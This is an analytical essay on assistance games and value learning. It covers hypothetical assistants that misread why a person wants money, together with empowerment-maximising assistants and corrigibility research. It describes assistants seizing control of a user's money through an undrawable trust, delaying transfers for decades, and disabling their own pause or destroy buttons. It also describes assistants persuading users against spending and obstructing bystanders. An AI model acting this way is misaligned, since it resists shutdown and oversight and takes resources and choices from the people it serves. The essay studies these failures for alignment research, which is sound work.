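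A worse conflict concerns the purchase itself. An assistant that is certain of the reward it wrongly inferred values the boat as little as the hoarder did, so it concludes that Alice is about to make an expensive mistake. It could try to talk her out of it, but it could also put the money into a trust in her name, with itself as manager and no withdrawals allowed. The money would still legally be hers and count as hers under the reward, but the assistant would control it. An AI that increases what it controls is seeking power even if it owns nothing, so rewarding it for Alice's wealth rather than its own does not rule out power-seeking.

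### When holding the money pays

An assistant can also have a reason to keep money in its own account for a while before handing it over. This can be sensible, as when a person leaves savings with a fund manager. A made-up case shows when an assistant that misreads why people want money would do this, and for how long.

Suppose money grows at a rate $g$ a year while the AI holds it and not at all once Alice has it. Under the misread reward, she gets a credit of 1 a year for each unit in her own account and none for money the AI is holding. If the AI hands over an amount $B$ today, her credits are worth

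$$B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \cdots = \frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

If it waits a year, it hands over $B(1+g)$, but everything arrives a year later and counts for $\gamma$ times as much:

$$\gamma\,\frac{B(1+g)}{1-\gamma}$$

Waiting is therefore better when $\gamma(1+g) > 1$. With a discount factor of 0.95, this requires a growth rate above about 5.3 per cent. The AI transfers the money at once if growth is 3 per cent, where the product is 0.979, and holds it if growth is 10 per cent, where the product is 1.045.

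A year later the AI faces the same comparison with a larger sum, so it waits again. With no end date, it delays every time, and Alice never receives anything. Her credits add up to zero, the worst possible result by the AI's own measure, even though each decision to wait looked like an improvement.

An end date cures this. If $N$ years of credit remain, the sums above stop after $N$ terms, or after $N-1$ if the AI waits, and waiting is better when

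$$\gamma(1+g) - 1 > g\,\gamma^{N}$$

At 10 per cent growth, this holds for 16 years or more and fails for 15. The AI therefore keeps the money until 15 years of credit remain. For an Alice with 40 years ahead of her and 1 unit to begin with, the results are as follows:

| Growth while the AI holds the money | $\gamma(1+g)$ | Transfer, with 40 years ahead | Amount transferred | Transfer, with no end date |
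|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.979 | at once | 1 | at once |
| 6% | 1.007 | at once | 1 | never |
| 10% | 1.045 | after 25 years | 10.8 | never |
| 20% | 1.140 | after 34 years | 492 | never |

The better the AI is at investing, the longer it holds the money and the more it holds. At a 10 per cent return, its plan scores 32.3, compared with 17.4 for an immediate transfer, so it has a substantial incentive to delay the transfer. For 25 years, an observer who looked only at the accounts could not distinguish this assistant from the hoarder that had adopted Alice's reward.

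With the correct reward, the assistant still takes custody of Alice's money, but only until it can buy what she wants. Suppose she wants money only for a boat that costs 3 units and is worth 10. Once the assistant has 3 units, buying now is worth 10 and buying next year is worth 9.5, whatever the growth rate, so it buys the boat and stops accumulating money. If it has only 2.8 units, growing at 10 per cent a year, it keeps them for one more year and buys the boat with 3.08.

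An assistant that holds Alice's money for a long time still may not have misread her. If she enjoyed every further unit she spent as much as the last, a perfectly informed assistant would keep investing for her whenever the growth outweighed her impatience. It could even wait forever, like the planner with no final year whose fund never paid out. The assistant would return the money if there were a limit to how much she could enjoy or how long she would live to enjoy it.

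The AI holds on to the money only because it grows faster in the AI's account than in Alice's. If the AI could make the same investments in an account that belongs to her, waiting to transfer the money would lose her a year's credit and gain nothing. A designer who wants the money to stay with Alice should therefore let the assistant invest it without owning it.

### Rewards that leave out the owner, and tools for the job

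A reward that ignores who owns the money removes even the assistant's reason to hand it over. Suppose each unit earns a reward of 1 a year, whether it is in Alice's account or the assistant's. A designer might innocently create such a reward by measuring their combined wealth. The assistant now loses no reward by keeping the money for a year, so any positive growth rate makes waiting worthwhile. At 3 per cent, where the earlier assistant transferred at once, a unit transferred today is worth 20, and a unit kept for one year first is worth 1 + 0.95 × 1.03 × 20 = 20.57.

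If the money would grow equally fast whoever held it, such an assistant would be indifferent to who held it, and a minor detail, such as a bank fee for transfers, would decide who ended up with it. The assistant could end up with the money even though nobody had given it a goal of acquiring anything for itself. The same happens if the reward was meant to be about Alice but the learner's description of the world has an entry for "money" and none for whose it is.

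An assistant's holdings can grow even when its reward correctly records the owner, because it needs things to work with. The example of the paperclip robot, which can make 90 items, leaves out the wire, the machine and the electricity. Suppose our money-minded assistant could buy a machine for 4 units that would let it earn 1 more unit a year from next year on. At a discount factor of 0.95, each unit it gives Alice brings credits worth 20. Buying the machine therefore gives up credits worth 80 and brings credits worth 380, so the assistant buys it. It keeps buying machines as long as somebody sells them on these terms.

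An assistant that knew about the boat would not buy the machine. Alice and the assistant can together afford the boat in the second year, and spending 4 units on a machine would delay the purchase. If the assistant instead infers that Alice has an open-ended goal, it has an open-ended use for tools, computing capacity and influence. This is the same instrumental convergence that applied to agents with goals of their own, except that the assistant is acting on someone else's behalf.

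Unlike the hoarder, the assistant would give up all of its machines if that helped Alice. If she could run them as well as it does, it would lose nothing by giving them to her, whereas the hoarder would lose the reward attached to them. Willingness to hand over the machines could show which kind of system an AI is, although an AI that really is better at running them could justify keeping them.

### Wanting an AI that gathers resources

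So far the assistant's interest in money has been an error, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI could usefully learn people's instrumental goals and pursue them as they stand. He calls this "narrow" value learning. In the "ambitious" kind, the AI learns what people ultimately want and could go on pursuing it without them. This requires answers to questions on which people are inconsistent or undecided, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, or what they owe to creatures that do not exist yet.

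Instrumental goals are often clearer. Most people know that they want to gain resources and influence, to understand the world better, and to stay in effective control of the AI systems they use. Christiano suggests that an AI could learn these goals and pursue them with all its ingenuity. If its users prefer, the resources would remain under meaningful human control, and the users could work out later what to do with them.

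Competition is a large part of the case. If some AIs gather resources for their own purposes, people who insist on working out the meaning of life before gathering any may find few left. Christiano expects that for most ways of gathering resources, an AI serving humans could do whatever a selfish AI would do and use the proceeds differently. In one version, the money goes into the helpful AI's own bank account. The AI would then normally hold the money, and the outcome would depend on whether people could get it back.

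In *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay whose title refers to an AI's willingness to let people correct it, Christiano also says he wants an AI to help "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". The requirement that people keep control separates his proposal from the misreading. An assistant that gathers money because Alice will want it for something may behave identically for years to one that believes she loves having money. They differ when she asks for 3 units to buy a boat, because spending the money serves the first assistant's purpose but counts as a loss for the second.

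He concedes that it is unclear whether anything short of the ambitious approach would be enough in the long run. A sufficiently clever machine could plan far better than any human, and people would eventually want to use those plans. Narrow learning, as he describes it, lets an AI correct mistakes its user would recognise, but not replace her plans for the coming months with radically different ones.

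### What counts as a resource

In online discussions of these ideas, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what an AI would learn from seeing that somebody wants resources. It might learn something like a price list, recording how much each useful thing is worth per gram in the circumstances it has seen. This would be fairly easy to learn but of little use in new circumstances. Or it might learn a general concept of resources, which would let it recognise them in a strange environment and compare their value. Dai thought the general concept would be very useful but doubted that we could realistically hope for an AI to learn it. He asked how anyone could determine what resources are worth in an unfamiliar situation without at least a rough idea of what they are for.

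The researcher he was talking to had the general concept in mind. An AI might learn some of people's terminal goals, such as avoiding death and being happy rather than suffering, and use them to work out which means are helpful without trying to maximise those goals directly. A good human assistant does something similar for an employer. But this reply gives up part of the appeal of narrow learning, because the AI now has to learn about ends. It needs to know them only roughly, which is easier, but how roughly is an open question.

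Dai also asked how a learner would notice that a resource had stopped being useful. If the dollar lost most of its value, an AI that had learned to value dollars might sell all its user's other possessions to get them. The answer was that by default it wouldn't notice. The user would have to keep the AI on track by giving it more data, though the AI could quite possibly work out when to ask for it. Suppose that all prices rise tenfold. An assistant that credits Alice with a reward of 1 for every unit of money would assign ten times as much reward to selling her furniture, although the proceeds would buy no more than before. An assistant that represented the link from money to boats, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, would take into account that a boat now costs 30 units, and would value selling the furniture no more than before.

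While waiting for an answer, the AI could keep its user's options open. Dai worried that this is also hard to learn without knowing the goals behind it. He compared it to a multiplication table, which is a mass of unrelated facts to anybody who doesn't understand multiplication. I think this is too pessimistic for everyday cases, since an AI doesn't need to know what a house is for to learn that selling it is harder to undo than waiting until Monday.

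Dai's other objection concerned resources whose value the user does not recognise. Christiano replied that if a user expects other people's AIs to be gathering more useful resources than hers, then by her own judgement her AI would do better to gather those. Dai answered that knowing this might not help her. If he were playing chess against a superhuman program, he might know that it was taking better positions, but his only option would be to hand every decision to a program of his own that played directly to win. Such a user might keep up with her competitors, but it is unclear whether she would still be in control once she could no longer follow what her AI was doing.

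### What control has to include

At the least, Alice has to be able to take the money out, spend it on something the assistant considers foolish, and tell the assistant to stop earning more, even when the sums become large. Ownership on paper is not enough, since she has that even with the trust she cannot draw on. Her control has to limit which plans the assistant may consider. If the assistant instead faced a fixed penalty for keeping money where Alice can't reach it, a large enough sum would outweigh the penalty, just as it outweighed the hoarder's scruple about stealing.

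Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an exact definition for the simplest kind of control, the ability to switch an AI off. It has three requirements:

- The AI is obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- The human is vigilant, meaning that she gives the order whenever, on the information she has, shutting down would be better for her than letting the AI continue. The AI has to make sure of this, so it cannot keep her in the dark.
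- The AI is cautious, meaning that if it were shut down, the human's expected utility would be no lower than a neutral level, which they set at zero.

They prove that an AI that meets all three requirements has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. Without the last requirement, an AI could avoid being switched off by making itself indispensable, which it can do by holding a person's resources. If Alice has entrusted her 3 units to the assistant and they would be lost when it shuts down, she loses the boat by switching it off. Even if she is fully informed and free to switch it off, she may have good reason not to. An account that passes to her automatically when the assistant shuts down would remove the problem.

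The definition does not cover everything that Christiano's argument needs. Carey and Everitt note that an AI could satisfy it while manipulating people about matters other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. Their example is an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates a human into giving it more computing capacity. The human could switch it off at any time, but would be right not to. Control over an AI that gathers resources has to cover how it gets them and what it does with them, as well as whether it stops.

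The assistant's reason for accepting control also matters. In an assistance game, it follows Alice's instructions because they are evidence of what would raise her reward. Christiano warns in *Corrigibility* that if the AI's way of inferring her values differs even slightly from what she would conclude on reflection, the two can become adversaries. He would rather the AI learn directly that she wants control. He argues that an AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a machine to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. If he is right, an assistant could be badly wrong about why Alice wants money and still know that she wants to be able to spend it.

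*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes building this acceptance into the goal. The method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates to that goal, so the AI gains nothing by preventing an update. In tests on simulated grid worlds, and on language models given the idea in their prompts, this led the AIs to accept correction. The method addresses whether people can change the AI's goal, but who can spend the money in the meantime needs a separate answer. Other researchers train assistants to increase what people are able to do, without inferring a reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this approach over many time steps.

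It also matters who judges whether Alice is in control. If the assistant tries to maximise how satisfied she says she is with her access to the money, it can succeed by misleading her. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay on Christiano's earlier work, discusses a way to avoid this, in which the AI judges each plan by what the human would think of it now. Alice as she is today would object to a plan to persuade her that she never wanted a boat, even if it would leave her content.

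Alice can't inspect every plan, so the assistant needs a learned substitute for her judgement, and the essay leaves open what happens when she and the substitute disagree. It also raises the difficulty that a copy of her judgement has only her knowledge. She can say what she thinks of locking up her savings for 25 years, but she may have no opinion on an investment that depends on a technology nobody has invented yet, and the largest gains could well come from such plans.

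## Assistants built to maximise the human's power

An assistant that has misread Alice increases her means and ignores what she wants them for. Some researchers build assistants that do this on purpose, because people's goals are hard to guess and a wrong guess can do harm. These assistants are the closest available test of what the misreading does under assistance, because they work for a human and treat her means as an end.

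### How much a person's actions matter

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and others proposed *empowerment* as a measure of how much an agent's actions influence the states that follow. Suppose Alice picks one of four doors at random. If each door leads to a different room, an observer who knows her choice knows which room she will be in, which is 2 bits of information. If all four doors lead to the same room, her choice makes no difference, so her empowerment is zero.

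Vivek Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to long stretches of time in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. The influence of the human's action $a^H_t$ at time $t$ is

$$I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s_t, a^H_t)}{P(s^+ \mid s_t)}\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the present state and $s^+$ is a later state picked at random, with nearer ones more likely. For the four rooms, the fraction is 1 divided by ¼, and the logarithm of 4 is 2. The assistant tries to maximise the discounted total:

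$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Myers and colleagues call this *effective* empowerment because it depends on how the person actually chooses. Klyubin's original measure takes the highest value that any way of choosing could produce, so it measures what the person could do. The two can differ a lot. Alice always buys the boat in year 3, so an observer learns nothing new from her action and her effective empowerment at that moment is zero, although she could have done many other things.

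Neither version of the measure has a term for what Alice enjoys. Under the original, a year in which she could buy a boat gets the same score whether or not she wants one.

### Tests in a simulated kitchen

Computing the formula exactly requires the probability of every later state. Myers and colleagues instead train two neural networks to identify which later states really followed from a given moment. Only one network receives the human's action as input. If including the action makes the later state much easier to identify, the action probably influenced it, so the difference between the two networks' scores can serve as the assistant's reward.

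The first test of the method used a grid where a simulated human walks to a goal and the assistant moves obstacles. With two obstacles, the method did about as well as an older one by Yuqing Du and others, which estimates empowerment from how widely random behaviour spreads out. With more obstacles, the new method did much better than the older one, which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

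The harder test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A policy trained by behavioural cloning played the human, who cooks while the assistant moves ingredients and dishes around. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
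| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent. In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It was following the human's lead, so her action had more effect.

The comparison with inferring a reward is less informative than it looks. The assistant that inferred one was a weak example, since it barely beat the random assistant in the first kitchen and did far worse in the third. The kitchens also gave the empowering assistant few chances to make the kind of mistake that would matter for Alice, because a cook with more options can usually serve more dishes.

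Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward that people with different goals would get, $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better action, and $e$ is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the average is over people whose goals cover all possible states evenly, so the theorem promises nothing to any particular person. Thorstad's objection to arguments from random goals applies here as well.

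The objective can conflict with what people want. In the paper's example, a couple who have a child lose many of their holiday options, but an assistant should not discourage them from becoming parents.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to complete only text that another model can easily predict, such as boilerplate code, and then stops. The person types less and still makes the design decisions.

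### Counting the goals a person can reach

An AI could give a person influence without giving her control. In an online discussion of empowerment, a critic imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would have enormous influence, but she could not use it to get anything she wanted.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that handles this better. Their robot considers a wide range of goals that a person $h$ might have, and forms no belief about which of them she actually has. For each goal $g$ it estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that she would reach it from state $s$ if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what she doesn't know. Her power, in bits, is

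$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

They set $\zeta$ to 2, so that an unreliable chance counts for less than its probability.

Suppose a robot does task A or task B depending on which of two buttons Alice presses. If the buttons are labelled and she never makes mistakes, she can reach either goal for certain, so $X$ is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If the buttons are unlabelled, she can only guess, so she reaches either goal with probability ½. $X$ is then ¼ + ¼ = ½, and her power is −1 bit. Klyubin's measure gives 1 bit in both cases, because the button she presses determines the outcome whether or not she knows which button does which task. A robot that maximises the new measure therefore has a reason to label its buttons.

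When several people are present, the robot's reward in each state is

$$U(s) = -\left(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\right)^{\eta}$$

with $\xi$ set to 1 and $\eta$ slightly above 1, which discourages the robot from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. Suppose two people can each reach two goals for certain. The sum in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes one person's choice away, her share alone rises to 1, so the total is above 1 however many options the other person gains. No increase in someone else's power can make up for taking away a person's last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops this kind of objective for whole populations, again with a fair balance of power between people and over time.

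The robot maximises its total "softly", meaning it usually picks better actions over worse ones but does not always pick the best. This is supposed to limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in one small simulation, where a locked door separated a human from the square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where she wanted to go.

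They derived their other findings from small invented situations. In one, the robot asks for confirmation before it obeys an order. If a patient human gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks twice, which raises her discounted chance of getting the right result from 0.90 to 0.99. The robot also avoids offering her so many options that she would choose badly.

An assistant built to maximise a person's power can resist her purely because it is so useful to her, which is a bad reason for a machine meant to make her powerful. Suppose she can reach about 100 goals with a robot's help, and the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. If it expects her to press each button 1 per cent of the time, it usually lets her pause it but not destroy it, because she would then lose its help for good. If she could reach only about one goal without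 it, it disables both buttons.

Another example shows how the robot could end up with more power than the human. The robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a human can read. The robot gives the human those switches and keeps the rest, because she could not use the rest and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box held ten switches, four with readable labels, then after ten boxes the human would have 40 switches and the robot 60.

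The robot's reward counts only her power, but it still gathers switches because it has to open boxes to get the ones she can use. It uses the switches it keeps only when it needs them to open the next box. Heitzig and Potham suggest that research could work the same way if an AI made discoveries that only it could understand.

### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other people to arrange their work. The assistant can have this effect without aiming for it or even detecting it.

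Disempower-Grid is a set of simulated worlds built to study such effects. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and it contains an assistant, the user it helps, and a bystander. The user and the bystander follow fixed route-planning programs. Each gets 1 point for reaching a goal square, and the goal then moves to another square. The assistant's training ignores the bystander.

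The researchers measure the bystander's loss by comparing the trained assistant $\pi_A$ with a reference assistant that acts at random:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode, with later moments discounted. The bystander loses power if $D_B$ is above zero. They also prove that this happens when the assistant often helps the user in ways that reduce the bystander's power, and the bystander loses more from those moves than it gains from everything else the assistant does. The theorem is little more than bookkeeping, but it shows that the loss depends on both the moves the assistant chooses and the moves the layout allows.

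They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to get the user to her goal. They call the second objective "goal inference", but the assistant could observe the goal, so it had nothing to misread. The bystander lost power in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
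|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large difference in the others. More capability did not always mean more harm. The empowering assistant's rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent once it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

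These rates count any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would show a loss in about half of the layouts. Rates between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm. The 96 per cent rate is stronger evidence, especially because the random assistant in that comparison presumably also froze the bystander sometimes.

Yang and colleagues looked closely at layouts with the largest losses and found a different mechanism at each level of capability:

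- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened only when it was maximising empowerment.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run.
- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
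- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever it tried to move near the user.

The researchers suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's route. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since it already estimated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moved at random.

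A possible remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowering assistant had reduced the bystander's power in 106 of them. The new objective increased it in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected fewer points and the bystander more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much an assistant owes to people other than its user. The sum weights the two people equally, but other weights are possible.

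The assistant with the worst rate knew exactly what its user wanted, which is worrying for Alice's neighbours. An assistant that understood that Alice wanted a boat could still outbid them for the last mooring in the harbour. Misreading her would probably add to the harm, because an assistant that thinks she wants unlimited money would never stop competing with them.

### Would the assistant let her spend it?

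Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the broadest case for this kind of assistant. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that wealth, knowledge and influence help with nearly any long-term goal. If so, an AI that gives people more of these would serve their goals without having to know what those goals are. It would keep doing so when their values changed, whereas an AI with a detailed but mistaken model of those values might make the mistake permanent. Cannell argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design and differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. He admits that people could not tell the two apart by their words and actions alone.

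In the discussion of the essay, several critics objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Alice's savings show why. Suppose that having 3 units in hand gives her eight different things she could do that year, which is 3 bits in Klyubin's original measure, and that having 1 unit gives her two, which is 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals from year 3 onward are:

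| What happens in year 3 | Bits that year | Bits in each later year | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her savings and spends only her yearly income | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Alice buys the boat | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| The assistant locks her savings away | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Buying the boat reduces her power by 18 bits, and her enjoyment of it doesn't count. Locking the money away is even worse by this measure, because money she can't spend gives her no options. The assistant scores highest if she remains free to spend her savings but never does, so it has a reason to talk her out of wanting to spend them.

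One critic feared that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, and would gladly persuade or rewrite him into wanting power as an end. Another asked how the formula could distinguish an AI that gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday from one that spends Monday brainwashing her to want more power. In both cases, she would be better at getting resources from Tuesday on.

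Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to earn wealth for people directly than to make them better at earning it. That is a reasonable answer about earning, but it doesn't address spending. The assistant still gains 18 bits if it persuades Alice to keep her 3 units, regardless of how she got them.

Effective empowerment would give a different result. If the assistant persuaded Alice to save every year, her actions would become predictable and her effective empowerment would fall to zero. It is higher when she keeps making varied choices, which is healthier than hoarding but still not the same as getting what she wants.

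Two small experiments show assistants holding people back in this way. In one, described in Cannell's essay, Tim Franzmeyer and others had an assistant try to maximise the number of places another agent could reach. When the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked that agent from entering a tunnel with few options inside, although a large reward lay at the end. When it planned further ahead, it opened a door and got out of the way. In the other experiment, Du and others tested an AI co-pilot for a simulated lunar lander. A moderate weight on empowerment helped the pilot land, but with too much weight the co-pilot tended to take over and hover, because a landed craft has fewer places to go.

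Cannell thought the lander game was too short to be evidence against his view, because a real pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep far more options by landing safely than by hovering. That is a fair point about landers, and a longer horizon did stop the blocking in the maze. With money, however, looking further ahead can make the problem worse, because each unit Alice keeps counts as an option for more years. An end date eventually made the assistant with custody of her money hand it over, but it would not help much here. Even in her last year, this assistant would only become indifferent to her spending the money.

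Cannell largely accepted that maximising long-term power favours saving. He added that much spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, paying for a trip with friends can strengthen the friendships. But he granted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is just a pleasure that costs money. He suggested that the AI could learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment only for the long term. This seems sensible, but the AI would still have to infer what people enjoy, with the same risk of getting it wrong.

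### Power is not the same as money

An assistant built to maximise Alice's power differs in some useful ways from one that models her as loving money. The latter might lock her savings in a trust, but an assistant maximising her power would score lower on its objective by doing so, as the table shows.

The two objectives also reward gains differently. In Klyubin's measure, going from 8 options to 16 adds 1 bit, but going from 1,000 to 1,008 adds only about 0.01 bits. Under the misreading, each extra unit of money adds as much reward as the one before. Diminishing rewards make it harder for a large gain to outweigh everything else, though an assistant with no other objective would still pursue the small gains. Neither objective specifies who should hold the resources. If the assistant reliably gives Alice money whenever she asks, the money in its own account also adds to her options.

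The experiments only partly apply here. They show that an assistant that tries to increase a person's power can be useful, but may also obstruct her or other people. But none of the simulated people had savings that could grow for decades. The assistants were also designed to pursue this objective, so the experiments can't show how often an assistant would adopt it by mistake. An assistant that has misread what Alice wants may revise its belief when it sees her buy the boat, but one built to maximise her power has no such belief to revise.

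## Whether the assistant finds out that it has misread the human

An assistant that holds a belief about Alice's reward can revise it when she does something unexpected. This is a large part of the case for assistance games, because the designer doesn't have to write down her reward correctly. The assistant starts out unsure of it and keeps learning from what she does. If it wrongly suspects that she wants money for its own sake, her behavior should eventually correct it, but that depends on what the assistant considered possible at the start and on whether its help leaves her a chance to show what the money is for.

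### What one purchase can change

Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, "money is the end" and "money is a means", and gives each a probability of 0.5. When Alice takes an action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the first:

$$P(\text{end} \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{end})\,P(\text{end})}{P(a \mid \text{end})\,P(\text{end}) + P(a \mid \text{means})\,P(\text{means})}$$

She saves in years 1 and 2. If she would do that with probability 0.95 under either hypothesis, the formula gives 0.475/0.95, which is 0.5 again. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the general point that a robot learns nothing from an action equally likely under both goals.

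In year 3 she buys the boat. Somebody who loved money might do this on a whim, with a probability of 0.1, while somebody who wanted the money for a boat would do it with a probability of 0.9. The belief that money is the end falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. If she then spends her income in year 4, and the same two probabilities apply, it falls to about 0.01. An assistant that starts with a stronger belief needs more evidence:

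| Belief that money is the end, at the start | After she buys the boat | After she also spends in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant in the last row gave the correct reading a probability of zero. This makes the second term in the denominator zero, so the fraction equals 1 whatever Alice does. Even if she bought a boat every year, the assistant would attribute the purchases to repeated mistakes.

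Even a belief of 0.1 may not be low enough, because the assistant would favour hoarding her everyday income at any belief above 0.1. Only her spending in year 4 settles the question.

### Evidence that tells the readings apart

Spending is the clearest sign that Alice wants money for something else, but she can spend only when something she wants is for sale. Another sign is that she stops earning once she has what she wanted. This is weaker evidence, because people also stop when they are tired, and the participants who overearned chocolates kept earning them without wanting the surplus.

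She might also turn down money that would buy nothing she wants. She would probably do so only if taking it meant giving something up, since nearly anyone would accept free money. Suppose she already has more than she will ever spend, and she could earn an extra unit by giving up an evening that is worth 0.5 to her. If she wants money only for what it buys, the extra unit is worth nothing to her and she stays at home. If having a unit in the bank is worth 1 a year to her, the extra unit is worth 10 in total and she goes to work.

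The assistant could ask the human whether she would still want more money if she could never spend it. It would learn less by asking only whether she wants more money, because she would say yes whether she values money for itself or for what it buys. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such questions because it trains a model to produce single responses that people rate highly, whereas an assistance game rewards the assistant for finding out what the user wants. Her answer could still be wrong, since people don't always know why they save.

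### Help that produces evidence and help that hides it

If the assistant's misreading leads it to give Alice its earnings, she can afford the boat in year 2 instead of year 3, so the assistant gets evidence of its mistake sooner.

An assistant that manages all of Alice's money may prevent the purchase that would correct its misreading. In the custody example with 10 per cent growth, the assistant kept the money for 25 years, during which Alice would have had no money to buy a boat. A trust with no withdrawals has the same effect. The assistant might still learn from her complaints, but only if it treats them as evidence about her reward.

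Very generous help can make Alice's motive hard to infer. If the assistant gives her 20 units a year and she can enjoy spending only 5, her balance rises by 15 a year whether or not she loves money. A learner that counted this as saving would become more confident that she loves money. A better one would leave its belief unchanged, because both hypotheses predict the rise, and wait for an occasion when she has to give something up to have more money.

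Waiting has a drawback too. *MindZero* (2026) describes a simulated construction task in which a helper must infer which two coloured blocks a human wants to put together. If it takes too long, it can't help much, but if it guesses too early and wrongly, it incurs a large penalty for helping towards the wrong goal and changing course later. With money, an early mistake does little harm if Alice can still spend what she receives, but far more if the assistant has locked the money away. An assistant that is unsure of her motives therefore has good reason to prefer help that it can undo.

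### When a correction looks like agreement

A confident assistant may carry on with the wrong plan even after an action that should have warned it. In the main example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot add blocks to a stack of two. The human wants one of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second, the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top.

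Suppose she wants both blocks at the side, but the robot is 80 per cent sure that she wants the mixed shape. She puts a block at the side. The robot expects her to do this half the time if she wants the mixed shape and every time if she doesn't, so its confidence that she wants both at the side rises only from 20 to 33 per cent. It then puts a block on top, which completes the mixed shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have completed the same shape by adding one at the side. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the mixed shape, she can't stop it from building that shape.

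The robot can fix this by assuming that she chooses her action partly to inform it. They can then settle on a convention in which a block on top means the mixed shape and a block at the side means the other one. If the human is perfectly reliable, a single block makes the robot certain of the right shape, even if it strongly believed the opposite, as long as it gave the right shape some probability. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the human.

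Alice could spend her unit in year 1 to show that she doesn't love money for itself. She would lose only 0.54, from the delay to her boat, whereas somebody who got 1 a year from each unit in the bank would lose 9 by doing the same. Her spending would therefore be a convincing signal, provided the assistant recognised it as one.

### When it pays to let her decide

Until the evidence arrives, Alice is safer if the assistant lets her overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an assistant would choose to do so. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. The action is worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$, while the robot has only a belief about it.

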